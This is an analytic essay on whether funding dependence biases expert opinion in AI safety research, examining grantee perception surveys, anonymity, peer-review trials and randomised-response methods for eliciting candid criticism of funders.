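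In some of the article's examples, people are chosen because they are already known and trusted. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for his research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew. The AI Alignment Forum, a leading site for technical discussion, admits authors whom existing members trust, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Neither practice requires anyone to hold a particular opinion, but people who already know and trust one another are more likely to have read the same things.

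Researchers defend these habits mainly by saying they are faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Outsiders also contributed to the field's isolation. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, recalled that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". Researchers who took it seriously therefore had few people outside the field to work with.

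*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) measured one part of this separation by analysing more than 6,000 papers. It found only weak links between AI safety and AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned largely with present harms such as discrimination. This gap alone does not establish which side caused it or whether funding contributed. Critics of AI safety also have their own filters. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue containing Ahmed's paper, told Hendrix that she had gathered papers about power in AI research that were struggling to find a publisher.

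The most relevant evidence on candour is a pilot study of ten alignment papers in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026). Nine papers discussed their own limitations or remaining risks in some detail, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. With only ten papers, the true rate of outside checking could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded them alone. Still, the result shows that authors can be open about the weaknesses they see without anyone outside checking for others.

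### What if the funder picks competent people?

The best counterargument is that a funder's grantees may agree with it because it chose skilled researchers. If a claim is true, skilled researchers should be more likely to believe it.

The earlier example also fits this explanation. Suppose 100 of the 200 researchers are highly skilled, and 75 of them believe the claim, while 25 of the other 100 do. The funder gives grants to 80 of the skilled researchers without asking what they believe. On average, 60 of the grantees are believers and 20 are doubters, as before. Someone who saw only the grantees and their opinions could not tell whether the funder had chosen them for skill or for agreement.

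This reply holds only if the funder can recognise skill without using agreement as a sign of it. A programme officer can check whether an experiment was sound or whether an engineer's code runs. He has much less evidence when he judges someone's views about the next twenty years, and he may take a conclusion close to his own as a sign of good judgement. If so, his grantees will agree with him whether or not he is right.

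Rejected applicants could help separate the two explanations. In both versions of the example, the funder rejects 40 believers and 80 doubters, but the share of believers among the skilled ones differs. If the funder chose applicants for skill, 75% of the skilled applicants it rejected should believe the claim, the same share as among its grantees. If it chose them for agreement, and skill had nothing to do with belief, only a third should, the same share as among all rejected applicants. Reviewers who did not know the applicants' opinions or the funder's decisions would have to judge who was skilled.

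Renewals offer another clue about whether a funder selects for skill or agreement. A funder that selects only for skill would still have 75% believers after the second round, because all its grantees were already skilled, while one that selects for agreement would have 90%. The clue is weaker in practice because skill varies by degree and new evidence can change people's minds between rounds.

People who have left the field could say whether they had doubts before their funding ended. For example, a survey of company-funded cardiologists taken after Winkle lost his contracts would have missed him, even though his doubts came from evidence. Former grantees may have grievances or find reasons to think less of work they have given up, so their accounts need checking against what they wrote at the time.

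Some experts never apply for funding. If only 60 believers and 20 doubters had applied in the example, the funder could have accepted everyone and 75% of grantees would still have been believers, with no rejected applicants to survey. Detecting this would require asking people outside the field, but many of them would not know the evidence well, so their disagreement might only reflect unfamiliarity. A fairer test would be to pay a random sample of machine learning researchers to study the arguments for a few weeks before answering. Volunteers would be unsuitable because they would again be people with a prior interest in the subject.

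A funder could also reduce selection directly by awarding some grants by lottery among proposals that pass a basic quality check, though it would have to give up choosing its favourites among them. In Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's simulations, an agency that distributed money at random counteracted the company's bias. Lottery winners and losers would start with similar views on average, so a later difference between them would suggest that the grant had changed what people believed or said. With 40 winners and 40 losers, however, only a difference of about 22 percentage points or more would stand out from chance.

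Making it safer for grantees to be honest does not solve this problem. If the foundation had turned down Orla's first application, her estimate of 1% would be missing from a survey of its grantees, however well the survey protected their identities. In an anonymous survey of the 40 grantees whose grants were renewed in the first example, 36 would sincerely express belief and 4 would express doubt. The funder would have to ask the other 160 researchers to learn that opinion was evenly divided.

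## What grantee surveys reveal and miss

Premise 4 is that the usual ways of collecting expert views do not undo the effects of dependence. Many funders try to overcome their grantees' caution with surveys that omit names, which might encourage grantees to write what they would not tell a programme officer.

### The Grantee Perception Report

The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit that advises foundations, introduced the best-known survey of this kind, the Grantee Perception Report, in 2003. A foundation pays the Center to survey every organisation the foundation supported in one fiscal year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Giving Charities a Voice* (2005). Each grantee answers roughly 60 questions about that foundation alone, many on a scale from 1 to 7, and can add written comments. The questions cover how fairly the foundation treats grantees, how responsive its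 staff are, how clearly it explains its goals and how much it has affected the grantee's field.

The foundation sees averages and comments but no names, so the survey is confidential in the sense used here. Grantees could also choose to answer anonymously (Center for Effective Philanthropy, 2019). Of the 43,304 grantees the Center invited on behalf of first-time users between 2003 and 2010, 68% replied. The rate can be lower now. The Center's *The David and Lucile Packard Foundation 2025 Grantee Perception Report* (2026) gives rates of 68% in 2004 and 50% in 2025, when 658 of Packard's 1,326 grantees replied.

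### Why comparison matters

Grantees overwhelmingly give their funders high ratings, which the Center for Effective Philanthropy (2020) explains by noting that receiving money is pleasant. In *Turning the Table on Assessment*, a chapter by the survey's developers, Buchanan, Bolduc and Huang (2005) report a blunter explanation: "you can only rate a benefactor so low". The Center therefore ranks each foundation's average against those of more than 350 other funders. These averages cluster closely, as Packard's 2025 results show.

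| Question (scale from 1 to 7) | Packard | 25th percentile | Median funder | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in approaching the funder with a problem | 6.32 | 6.16 | 6.33 | 6.49 |
| Responsiveness of staff | 6.34 | 6.20 | 6.45 | 6.63 |
| Openness to grantees' ideas about strategy | 5.31 | 5.16 | 5.43 | 5.71 |
| Pressure to change priorities to win the grant | 1.86 | 1.90 | 2.13 | 2.40 |

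Nearly two-thirds of funders scored higher than 6.34 out of 7 for responsiveness, a score that looks excellent on its own. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health funder, surveyed its own grantees for years, got good scores and changed nothing. It switched to the Center's survey in 2004. Its chief executive said the foundation had been getting As and Bs without realising that the average was about an A-minus.

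Comparing funders' ratings removes flattery only if grantees flatter every funder equally. If grantees add the same amount to every rating to please the funder, that amount cancels out when one rating is subtracted from another. But the amount may grow with dependence. Suppose grantees honestly rate one funder's approachability at 6.0 and another's at 5.7. The first funder pays a small part of its grantees' budgets and they add 0.1, while the second pays most of its grantees' budgets and they add 0.7. The published ratings are then 6.1 and 6.4, which puts the more approachable funder in the bottom quarter and the other above the median.

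This matters for AI safety because the Center's survey data come mostly from grantees who could survive without the grant. A typical grant from the median funder covers 4% of the recipient's annual budget, and Packard's figure is the same. By contrast, Coefficient Giving has supplied 89% of the Tarbell Center's recorded funding. If Coefficient Giving ranked its own ratings against the survey data, it would be comparing some very dependent grantees with others who depended much less on their funders.

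### Surveys that brought bad news

Even so, foundations have received unwelcome criticism through these surveys. The George Gund Foundation of Cleveland commissioned one in 2003. Its grantees were positive overall, but they criticised its Civic Affairs programme for ambiguous goals and confusing guidelines. The foundation closed the $1 million programme, which had supported gun control, racial equity and better city life, and moved the money elsewhere, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports.

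The Gund case is good evidence that grantees will criticise a funder through a survey, but it might not reassure other grantees. Candour can hurt an organisation even if the foundation punishes nobody. A group that depended on Civic Affairs grants may have helped to end the programme by complaining about the guidelines. Orla has the same worry when she considers telling her foundation that it spends too much on testing.

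*Can Feedback Fuel Change at Foundations?* (Buchanan, Buteau and Minhas, 2011) describes two more cases. In 2004 the Endowment for Health, a young foundation in New Hampshire, scored below almost all other funders on several important questions. One grantee complained of "constant questioning and criticism". Mary Vallier-Kaplan, the Endowment's chief operating officer, kept the results to herself for three or four days, and later called them "a punch in the stomach" (Parker (2011), in *Grantee Feedback Fuels Changes at Foundations*). Three years later the Endowment was among the leaders on many of the same questions. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation also received low ratings in its first comparative survey, including for fairness and responsiveness, and both of these ratings had risen significantly by 2009.

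Buchanan and colleagues then looked at all 59 foundations that had used the survey twice. Average ratings rose on twelve questions, most of all on how well the foundation understood its grantees' organisations. Ratings of the foundation's impact on those organisations rose at least slightly for 80% of the foundations. The rise was statistically significant for 32%, and 3% had a significant fall. Chance alone would produce a significant change in each direction for about 2.5% of foundations, so many of the rises reflect a real change in what grantees reported.

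The study had no control group, so it cannot show that the survey caused the change. Foundations that first used the survey in 2010 scored about the same as first-time users in 2003, so a general rise in grantees' ratings is an unlikely explanation. But the 59 foundations had chosen to repeat the survey, and Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge that foundations committed enough to do that might have improved anyway. Grantees may also have become more generous once they knew how much the ratings mattered. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's chief executive, for example, had written to grantees about the poor results of 2004, and posters outside the foundation's cafeteria compared the latest ratings with its targets.

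Some foundations took longer to respond. According to the Ford Foundation's *Closing the feedback loop*, four surveys between 2008 and 2017 consistently showed that the foundation had much to improve, and it made concerted efforts to apply the feedback in 2017. Ford's *In our Grantee Perception Report, there's room for improvement* reports that grantees in one survey rated it below the typical funder for fairness and for how comfortable they felt approaching it with a problem. A grantee who had made the same complaint in several of these surveys could reasonably have decided that complaining was futile, however well the Center protected her anonymity.

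### Open Philanthropy's remedies

Open Philanthropy wanted criticism in conversation as well as in surveys, and it wanted grantees to stop adopting its staff's passing suggestions against their own judgement. Even casual interest from staff could lead a prospective grantee to put a great deal of work into a plan. Besides building trust, talking to people too powerful to care and offering grantees an anonymous survey, Open Philanthropy advised its programme officers in Levine's post to:

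- ask questions that assume criticism exists, such as what the grantee would say if she were complaining about the funder by the water cooler;
- volunteer the faults they already see in their own work;
- reward critics, where possible by making some tangible change in response;
- seek out people who are habitually blunt, and ask other funders;
- tell grantees when a suggestion is only a passing thought, and that the grantee's judgement should prevail;
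- get approval from decision-makers before expressing strong interest in a proposal.

These remedies suit different reasons for silence. The water-cooler question invites criticism from a grantee who feels it would be out of place, and a visible change encourages one who thinks it would be useless. Neither does much for a grantee who fears losing her renewal, because the programme officer still knows who is speaking. The anonymous survey could help her, but it would do little about the officer's passing suggestions, since she may have rewritten her plan to follow them before the form arrives.

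Parts of the advice also conflict. Open Philanthropy favoured openness, yet its staff often had to hide how much they liked a type of work so that people would not plan around their interest. Applicants then had to guess what the funder wanted, and a wrong guess could distort their plans as much as knowing would have. When it published the post, Open Philanthropy was using its own survey instead of the Center's, so, like the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation earlier, it would not have known whether a rating of 6.3 out of 7 was good.

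### GiveWell's anonymous surveys

GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches and funds health and poverty programmes, also runs its own survey. It first invited anonymous feedback on its grantmaking in July 2024 and repeated the survey in 2025.

| | GiveWell, 2024 | GiveWell, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 55 | 122 |
| Replies | 32 (58%) | 80 (66%) |
| Invited after an investigation that led to no grant | 4 | 22 |
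| Replies from those people | 2 | 5 |
| Satisfaction with the investigation, out of 5 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Satisfaction with its length, out of 5 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

The first survey produced useful complaints. Thirteen people wrote about how GiveWell managed expectations about timing, and most thought it should explain its decision-making milestones better. Others had trouble when their main contact changed, or wanted clearer criteria. GiveWell published these complaints and said how it would respond.

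In 2025, 75 of the 100 people whose investigations had led to a grant replied to GiveWell's survey, compared with 5 of the other 22 (23%). People without a grant were 18% of those invited but 6% of those who answered. GiveWell did not publish separate ratings for the two groups, but a hypothetical example shows how this could affect the average. If the 75 gave an average of 4.7 and the 5 gave 3.1, the overall figure would be 4.6, as reported. If all 122 had replied and each group's average had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been 4.4, and about half of the improvement since 2024 would disappear.

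Events outside GiveWell may also have affected the ratings. Nine respondents praised its speed and flexibility after the US government froze and cut foreign aid. They may have been sincere, but an organisation that had just lost government money also had fewer alternatives to GiveWell, and so more reason not to offend it. A higher rating could reflect better service, greater dependence or both.

### Rejected applicants and people who never applied

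GiveWell at least invited some people it had not funded. By early 2011 the Center for Effective Philanthropy had surveyed grantees for 198 funders but rejected applicants for only 38, according to *Declined Applicants* (Manzione, 2011). The Paul Hamlyn Foundation in Britain is one funder that surveys both groups. In its 2025 survey, reported in the Center's *Key Findings and Recommendations from the Paul Hamlyn Foundation*, 60% of grantees and 32% of rejected applicants replied. Grantees rated the foundation's understanding of their organisation's strategy and goals at 5.95 out of 7, while rejected applicants rated it at 3.31.

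That gap of 2.6 points does not measure how much grantees flatter the foundation, because rejected applicants are disappointed and the foundation probably does understand its grantees better, having worked with them. Only 30% of the rejected applicants had any direct contact with staff before applying. Disappointment seems to lower ratings, since in an earlier survey, the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Applicant perception report*, applicants rejected at the first stage rated the foundation lower than those rejected at the second. The foundation's score of 3.31 from rejected applicants is also low compared with the scores other funders get from the people they reject, at the 23rd percentile.

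The two groups also differed on how much pressure they felt to change their priorities to win a grant. Grantees reported a typical amount, while rejected applicants' answers put the foundation among the 15% of funders that exert the most pressure. Grantees may have played down the pressure, or rejected applicants may have exaggerated it. Selection could also explain the gap even if everyone answered honestly, because an organisation that already shares the foundation's priorities has little to change and a better chance of a grant. A survey of grantees alone would suggest that the foundation distorts applicants' plans no more than other funders do.

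Rejected applicants aren't fully independent either. Four-fifths of those who answered the Paul Hamlyn survey would consider applying again, which gives them some reason to be polite.

Other potential critics never apply, and many funders give them no chance to. Packard makes 98% of its grants by invitation, and the median funder in the Center's data makes 64% that way. Surveys of grantees and rejected applicants would both miss a researcher whom Packard never invited. In AI safety, the OpenAI Foundation, Longview and Astralis also choose whom to approach. If one of them overlooked a good line of research, a survey might not reach the people best placed to point this out.

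### Complaints about service and criticism of strategy

Most of the bad news in these surveys was about poor service, such as slow answers, unclear guidelines and unfair treatment. Peter Frumkin, a professor of public affairs, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Center examined "customer satisfaction" rather than the success of the charities that foundations support. Packard's 2025 survey covered the foundation's effect on its field, how clearly it explained its strategy and whether it was open to ideas about that strategy. But none of the rating questions was about whether the foundation had chosen the right goals.

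The answers suggest that grantees find strategy harder to discuss than practical problems. The median funder scores 6.33 for how comfortable grantees feel approaching it with a problem, but only 5.43 for openness to their ideas about strategy. The questions are worded differently, so the 0.9 gap is only a rough guide. Packard's grantees gave an average rating of 3.82 for how much opportunity they had had to contribute to the strategy in their area.

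Some grantees did criticize strategy in their written comments. Packard had recently ended its arts funding and left some regions, and about a fifth of the responses to a question about possible improvements mentioned such changes. One grantee, commenting on the cuts, asked the foundation, "Have you not learned anything from the USAID debacle?" Center for Effective Philanthropy staff noted that most of this criticism came from grantees whose funding was ending, although they wrote only about a quarter of the responses. Departing grantees were therefore at least three times as likely as continuing ones to raise the subject.

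Fear could explain this difference, since departing grantees had less to lose. But the changes had also hurt them, while continuing grantees might not have objected to a strategy that still included them. To separate the two explanations, the Center could ask both groups about a decision that affected neither.

The question about pressure provides the best evidence in these surveys against premise 3. On a scale from 1 (no pressure to change priorities) to 7 (significant pressure), the median funder scores 2.13. That figure should be higher if most grantees had reluctantly rewritten their plans to win money. The score is reasonable evidence that grants covering 4% of a budget seldom force organisations to change direction, but it is weaker evidence about more dependent grantees, or about people who change their plans without feeling pressure. Some of Open Philanthropy's grantees may have done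 the latter after a passing remark.

A survey like Packard's would therefore record some of Orla's opinions much better than others. She could give her foundation a low mark for responsiveness because her grant came five months late, and use the comment box to criticise its spending on testing, if she dared. Her view that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% would not come up, because these surveys are about the funder, not the facts of the field.

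### Identified and anonymous answers

The most direct test of such surveys would compare the answers of similar grantees who respond with and without their names, but nobody appears to have published one. The Center for Effective Philanthropy promises "truly candid and reliable grantee feedback" on its page for prospective clients, *Grantee and Applicant Perception Report*. Grantees in the study of 59 foundations were offered anonymity, and some may have accepted, but the published method includes no comparison of their ratings with those of other grantees. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because grantees with harsh opinions may be more likely to choose anonymity.

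The nearest thing to a test comes from the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, a watchdog that published assessments of large foundations. Ranghelli and Moore (2015), in *Are Nonprofits Ready to Give Foundations Direct Feedback?*, report that 1,350 nonprofit leaders spent 20 to 30 minutes on its anonymous surveys and another 335 people gave interviews. The committee's website also had tools for sending criticism directly to the foundations' chief executives by email or Twitter, but nobody used them. In a poll on the site, 84% of respondents chose fear of being "blacklisted or defunded" as the top reason a nonprofit would not openly criticise a foundation.

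This fits the idea that people speak more freely when the funder cannot see their names, but other differences could have produced the same result. The committee conducted surveys and interviews, while the website relied on visitors to volunteer comments. Few visitors commented even though they could do so anonymously, so fear of exposure cannot be the whole explanation. The poll recorded what visitors believed about nonprofits in general, not what had stopped them personally, and people who visit a watchdog's website may be unusually suspicious of foundations.

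A foundation could test whether anonymity affects grantees' answers by telling a random half of them that their programme officer would see their names. A lower response rate in that half would also suggest that being identified discourages some grantees from responding. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1 point, Packard's 658 respondents would be enough to detect a difference of 0.15 points between the halves. With 80 respondents, the number GiveWell had in 2025, the difference would have to be about 0.44 points to be detectable. That is larger than the 0.33-point gap between funders at the 25th and 75th percentiles on how comfortable grantees feel raising a problem.

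## Anonymous criticism and its limits in a small field

Medical journals have tested whether reviewers judge research papers differently when they have to give their names. *Open versus blind peer review* explains that in single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote a paper but the authors do not know who reviewed it. Journals call these reviews anonymous, but they are confidential in the sense used here because the editor knows who the reviewers are. The experiments test what happens when the people being criticized learn the critic's name, which is also what a grantee worries about.

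### Signed and unsigned peer review

In early 1998 the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, sought two reviewers for each of 125 papers. For a trial reported in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (1999), van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues randomly chose one reviewer from each pair and asked to reveal that person's name to the paper's authors. Two editors rated every review without knowing which reviewers had agreed to be named.

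A specialist psychiatry journal later ran a similar trial. It asked its 322 reviewers whether it could reveal their names to authors, and 245 agreed. For each review these 245 wrote, the journal then chose at random whether to tell the authors the reviewer's name.

| | *BMJ* | Psychiatry journal |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews rated | 226 | 358 |
| Average quality, named reviewers (1 to 5) | 3.09 | 3.35 |
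| Average quality, unnamed reviewers (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 3.14 |
| Named reviewers who did not recommend rejection | 56% | 82% |
| Unnamed reviewers who did not recommend rejection | 51% | 67% |

Naming reviewers had little effect on the quality of their reviews. Both journals had decided beforehand that a difference of 0.4 points would matter to an editor, and even the psychiatry journal found a difference of only 0.2.

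The effect on harshness seems larger. At the psychiatry journal, unnamed reviewers recommended rejection 33% of the time and named reviewers 18% of the time. Allowing for sampling error, the true gap could be anywhere from about 6 to 25 percentage points. The 5-point gap at the *BMJ* could easily be chance, but its margin of error runs from −9 to 19 points, so the true effect there could also be as large as the psychiatry journal's. Reviewers are therefore probably more lenient when the author will know who they are.

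Lenient reviewers aren't necessarily dishonest. Named reviewers at the psychiatry journal spent about two hours on a review, compared with 1.65 hours for unnamed ones, and may have found merits that a quicker reader would miss. Neither trial checked whether the reviewers' criticisms were correct, so the trials don't show which group judged the papers better.

Some experts refused to review if it meant giving their names. At the *BMJ*, 35% of those asked to be identified declined to review, compared with 23% of those not asked, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 24 points. Nine of the 44 people who declined in the first group said they did so mainly because they opposed open review. At the psychiatry journal, 34 reviewers refused to be named and another 43 never replied.

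These refusals also limit what the psychiatry trial can show. It compared named and unnamed reviews only among people who had already agreed to be named, so it left out those who objected most. They continued to review anonymously, and their reviews scored 2.78 for quality, below both groups in the trial, so by that measure the journal could have done without them. But the score does not record whether a reviewer noticed a serious mistake that everyone else missed, and a foundation would not want to lose a critic who did.

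Journals can publish a review without naming the reviewer. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) examined 18,525 reviews written for five journals before and during a pilot in which the journals published the reports. Publication did not significantly change reviewers' recommendations, the time they took or their willingness to review. Reviewers could choose whether their names appeared, and only 8.1% agreed to be named. Bravo and colleagues conclude that publishing reports does no harm, at least when reviewers can protect their anonymity. They did not assign the change at random, so other developments over those years could have hidden an effect.

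In a later *BMJ* trial, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) tested the effect of warning reviewers that their signed reviews could appear online. According to *Open peer review* (2011), a summary by the science editors' association EASE, the warning had no important effect on the quality of reviews. It may have put some reviewers off, and those who took part may have spent longer on their reviews.

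A funder might therefore be able to publish grantees' criticisms without losing many critics, if it leaves out their names. But a reviewer seldom depends on the author for money, though the author might review her next paper harshly or speak against her on a hiring committee. Many grantees, by contrast, have no other funder that could become their main supporter, as *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* points out. The *BMJ* can also choose its reviewers from a great many doctors and scientists, and van Rooyen and colleagues warned that results might differ at small specialist journals, which have fewer reviewers to choose from. Names probably affect grantees' criticism more than these trials suggest.

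### Critics who depend on the person they judge

Employees who rate their own managers are in a position closer to that of grantees. Antonioni (1994), in *The Effects of Feedback Accountability on Upward Appraisal Ratings*, compared employees whose managers would see their names with employees who answered anonymously. The named employees gave their managers higher ratings, as premise 3 predicts, although the experiment could not show which ratings were more accurate.

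The employees preferred the anonymous version, while the managers preferred to know who had rated them. Scientific authors seem to agree with the managers. Of 346 who answered a *BMJ* questionnaire, 55% wanted to know their reviewers' names and 26% were against it. A funder that lets its own staff design a feedback form may therefore get one that asks for names. The staff may sincerely find signed comments more useful, but the form will also tend to produce higher ratings.

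A promise of anonymity is not always enough to get answers. Trust-Based Philanthropy Project's *Exploring the Principles* describes how one foundation asked its grantees' staff and board members to complete a survey, promising that their answers would be anonymous and that it would see only combined results. Very few grantees completed the survey. Robert Sterling Clark Foundation's *Exploring the Pillars of Trust-Based Philanthropy* (2018), the foundation's own account, adds that its staff sent reminders, "gently, then less gently", and thought about withholding grant money until the surveys came in.

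That threat would have defeated the purpose of the survey, because the foundation would have had to check which grantees had answered. Still, the low response does not prove that grantees disbelieved the promise. The survey was also meant to guide their own development, and they may have found it a chore. GiveWell's anonymous survey, which asked only about its grant investigations, got a much better response.

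Some people will not criticise a funder even in private. When the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy was assessing large foundations, the groups most reluctant to talk were associations whose members are foundations. Ranghelli and Moore report that these associations would not discuss their members' work even off the record. They know a lot about many foundations, but they want to keep all of the foundations under discussion as members.

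### How a comment identifies its author

A former funder, commenting on an effective altruism forum, had been troubled by how little honest feedback funders receive but doubted that anonymous surveys could provide it. The main problem is that someone with a specific criticism usually can't say much before the funder works out which grant she means, and therefore who she is.

Ranghelli and Moore, for example, quote an unnamed grantee of the Daniels Fund, an American foundation, who complained that the fund wanted the group to adopt a leadership curriculum called "cowboy ethics", which the group thought unsuitable for the young people it served. The quotation also describes those young people. A programme officer who had recommended the curriculum to only a few groups could probably guess who was speaking. Leaving out these details would have made the complaint safer, but it would also have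 given the fund much less to investigate.

A form with no space for comments can also identify people. Suppose Orla's foundation has 120 grantees, and its survey asks each one for three facts:

- her research area, from a list of six;
- the size of her group, in four bands;
- whether her grant is up for renewal.

There are 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 possible combinations, so an average of 2.5 grantees share each one, but some grantees share theirs with nobody. If the 120 were spread at random, about ten would be alone and another 25 would share with only one other grantee. Real grantees would be less evenly spread. Someone who runs a small group in a popular area would be well hidden, but the director of the only large group in her area would be identifiable.

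One extra detail makes Orla much easier to identify. Suppose one grant in ten arrived late, and she writes in the comment box that hers did. Assuming again that grantees are spread at random, there is a 78% chance that no other grantee fits all four facts. A friend or a language model could rewrite the comment to disguise her style, but the late grant would still point to her.

The director who gets 70% of her budget from one funder will speak only if she thinks the risk of losing the grant is below about 0.7%, and she puts that risk at 3% if her programme officer knows who she is. If he can only narrow the author down to n equally likely people, and he picks one at random to treat as the critic, her risk is 3%/n. That is 0.75% with four possible authors, which is slightly too high, and 0.6% with five. She therefore needs to be one of at least five possible authors, twice the average in the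 example.

The foundation could reach an average of five by dropping the question about renewals. But then it could not see whether grantees waiting for a renewal give kinder answers than the rest, which is one of the more useful things it could learn about fear from a survey. If it also dropped the question about size, an average of 20 grantees would share each research area, but the foundation would not know whether small groups had different complaints from large ones.

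The officer may also guess wrong. He could blame a complaint on a grantee known for being blunt when somebody else wrote it. She may not know that he suspects her, which would leave her no way to clear her name.

Hiding the results for small groups does not always protect the people in them. Suppose the foundation reports that 20 grantees in one area gave it an average of 6.00 out of 7 for fairness. After a late reply, the updated report gives an average of 5.81 for 21 grantees. The ratings added up to 20 × 6.00 = 120 before the late reply and 21 × 5.81 ≈ 122 after it, so the late grantee gave a 2. Anyone who knows who was late can work out her answer. In very small groups, even the respondents can work out one another's answers. Only two people whose investigations had led to no grant replied to GiveWell's first survey, so if GiveWell had published their average, each could have calculated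 the other's rating.

Optional anonymity creates a similar problem. Open Philanthropy recommended a grantee survey that "allows (or requires) anonymity", but requiring anonymity protects critics better than allowing it. If ten grantees work in one area and eight sign their answers, an unsigned complaint about that area must come from one of the other two. Leaving a form unsigned may also look like discontent. When nobody can sign, a missing signature doesn't distinguish critics from contented grantees. Most grantees have no reason to hide, but their unsigned forms make the few who do harder to identify.

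### Hiding the answer instead of the name

Survey researchers have another method for sensitive questions, which protects people even if somebody knows exactly who filled in each form. It is called randomised response, and Stanley Warner proposed the first version in 1965. In a later version, Orla's foundation might ask, "Have you held back a criticism of us in the past year because it might cost you money?" Each grantee privately rolls a die before answering:

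1. If she rolls a one, she answers "yes", whatever the truth is.
2. If she rolls a six, she answers "no", whatever the truth is.
3. If she rolls anything else, she answers truthfully.

Orla can now say "yes" and, if her programme officer ever asks, blame the die. The foundation can't tell whether she is telling the truth, but it knows how often a die lands on each number, so it can correct the total. If π is the true share of grantees who have held back a criticism, the expected share of "yes" answers is

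1/6 + (4/6) × π.

If 40% of the answers are "yes", then π = (0.40 − 0.167) / 0.667 = 0.35, so about 35% of grantees have held back a criticism, although the foundation does not know which ones.

The method makes the estimate less precise. With 80 honest answers to a direct question, the standard error on 35% would be √(0.35 × 0.65 / 80), or 5.3 percentage points. With the die, the standard error on the 40% is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 80), or 5.5 points, and dividing by 0.667 to estimate the true share raises it to 8.2 points. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 19% to 51%. The foundation would need around 190 randomised answers to match the precision of 80 direct ones, and a foundation in a small field may not have that many grantees.

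Comparisons between groups are even less precise. Suppose 40 of the 80 grantees are waiting for a renewal and 40 are not. The smallest difference the foundation could detect between them would be about 21 percentage points with direct questions and about 32 points with the die.

The protection is also incomplete, because a "yes" is still more likely to come from someone who has held back a criticism. A programme officer who knew only the overall rate would put the chance that Orla had done so at 35%. After seeing her "yes", he should put it at 73%. The foundation could protect her better by letting the die decide more of the answers, for example by requiring "yes" on a one or two and "no" on a five or six.

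| | Direct question | Die decides 2 rolls in 6 | Die decides 4 rolls in 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error with 80 respondents | 5.3 points | 8.2 points | 16.7 points |
| Chance that someone who says "yes" has held back a criticism | 100% | 73% | 52% |

With four rolls out of six, Orla's "yes" would reveal much less about her, but the foundation's estimate from 80 respondents would be 35%, plus or minus 33 points. In a small field, no setting of the die both protects respondents well and produces a useful estimate.

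The method also depends on respondents following the instructions. A nervous grantee who rolls a one may not want to answer "yes" when that isn't true of her. If a fifth of the people who roll a one answer "no" instead, the expected share of "yes" answers falls to 36.7% and the estimate falls from 35% to 30%. The people most afraid of the funder are probably the most likely to do this, so the method may underestimate fear where it is greatest.

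Randomised response suits some of Orla's opinions much better than others. The foundation could ask, "Do you think the chance of an AI catastrophe within twenty years is below 5%?" She believes it is 1%, so she could answer yes without anyone being sure that this was her view, and she would not need to explain her answer.

In a randomized response survey, a die roll tells some grantees to answer "yes" whatever they think. The foundation knows roughly how many false "yes" answers to expect, so it can subtract them. This method doesn't work for a grantee's written reasons for thinking that the foundation spends too little on protecting AI systems from theft, because a die roll can't produce a believable false paragraph about security. The foundation could tell some grantees to invent criticisms so that the real ones would be harder to trace, but it wouldn't know which criticisms anybody believed.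 It also couldn't subtract the false ones, because it couldn't predict how often grantees would invent each criticism.

The foundation could give grantees a list of criticisms and have them roll a die for each one, then estimate how many grantees share each criticism. But the foundation or its advisers would have to write the list, so it would leave out any mistake that none of them had noticed.

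### What funders and critics lose

Even perfect anonymity would have drawbacks, because funders often need to ask critics what they meant. If someone reports on an anonymous form that the foundation pushes groups to change their plans, staff will want to know which officer did so and whether he meant to give an instruction. Without answers, they may issue a general reminder that changes nothing.

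Protecting critics can also keep criticism from the people it concerns. *Do Feedback Loops in Philanthropy Create Stronger Accountability?* (2014), which describes the origins of the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy's assessments, recalls earlier work in which grantees had criticised particular grantmakers. Those who collected the criticisms did not pass them on, even in confidence. This protected the grantees, but the foundations could not reply or improve, and nobody could hold them to account. The writer came to see withholding the criticisms as "a great disservice" to both sides.

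A lasting pseudonym solves part of this problem by letting a critic answer questions, as happened when readers raised objections to the anonymous essay *Doing EA Better*. But every answer gives readers more facts that could identify the critic and more writing to compare with other people's. A long exchange about a particular grant probably would not be safe, though a short one about a widely known policy might be.

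Anonymous critics also get no credit for being right, which can be enough to keep someone silent. For example, the director who gets 70% of her budget from one funder would speak under her own name if public criticism raised her standing by an amount worth $20,000 to her. If the funder accepts only anonymous criticism, she loses that reward and her benefit is only $5,000. Her programme officer can still narrow the author down to 2.5 people on average, so her expected cost falls only to about $21,000 / 2.5 = $8,400. She says nothing because this is still more than her benefit. A funder that wants to hear from people like her should let critics sign public criticism, even if its survey does not allow names.

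A critic's name matters less when readers can check the claim. Stuart Buck, a former vice president of the foundation Arnold Ventures, argues in *No Pain, No Gain. The Dangerous Lack of Feedback Loops in Philanthropy* that grantmakers rarely hear critical feedback. In 2022, before FTX collapsed that November, he had doubts about the cryptocurrency exchange, whose founder was then a major donor to effective altruism. Buck writes on his forum page that he had to work up the courage even to hint at his concerns about a senior lawyer at the company. He later posted a fuller criticism but deleted it after readers downvoted it.

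His worries rested largely on published news reports, so an anonymous writer could have raised them just as well and would have had less reason to delete them. Orla's complaint about her late grant is different because the evidence is in her own emails. The foundation has copies of those emails, but it could only find them if it knew the complaint was hers.

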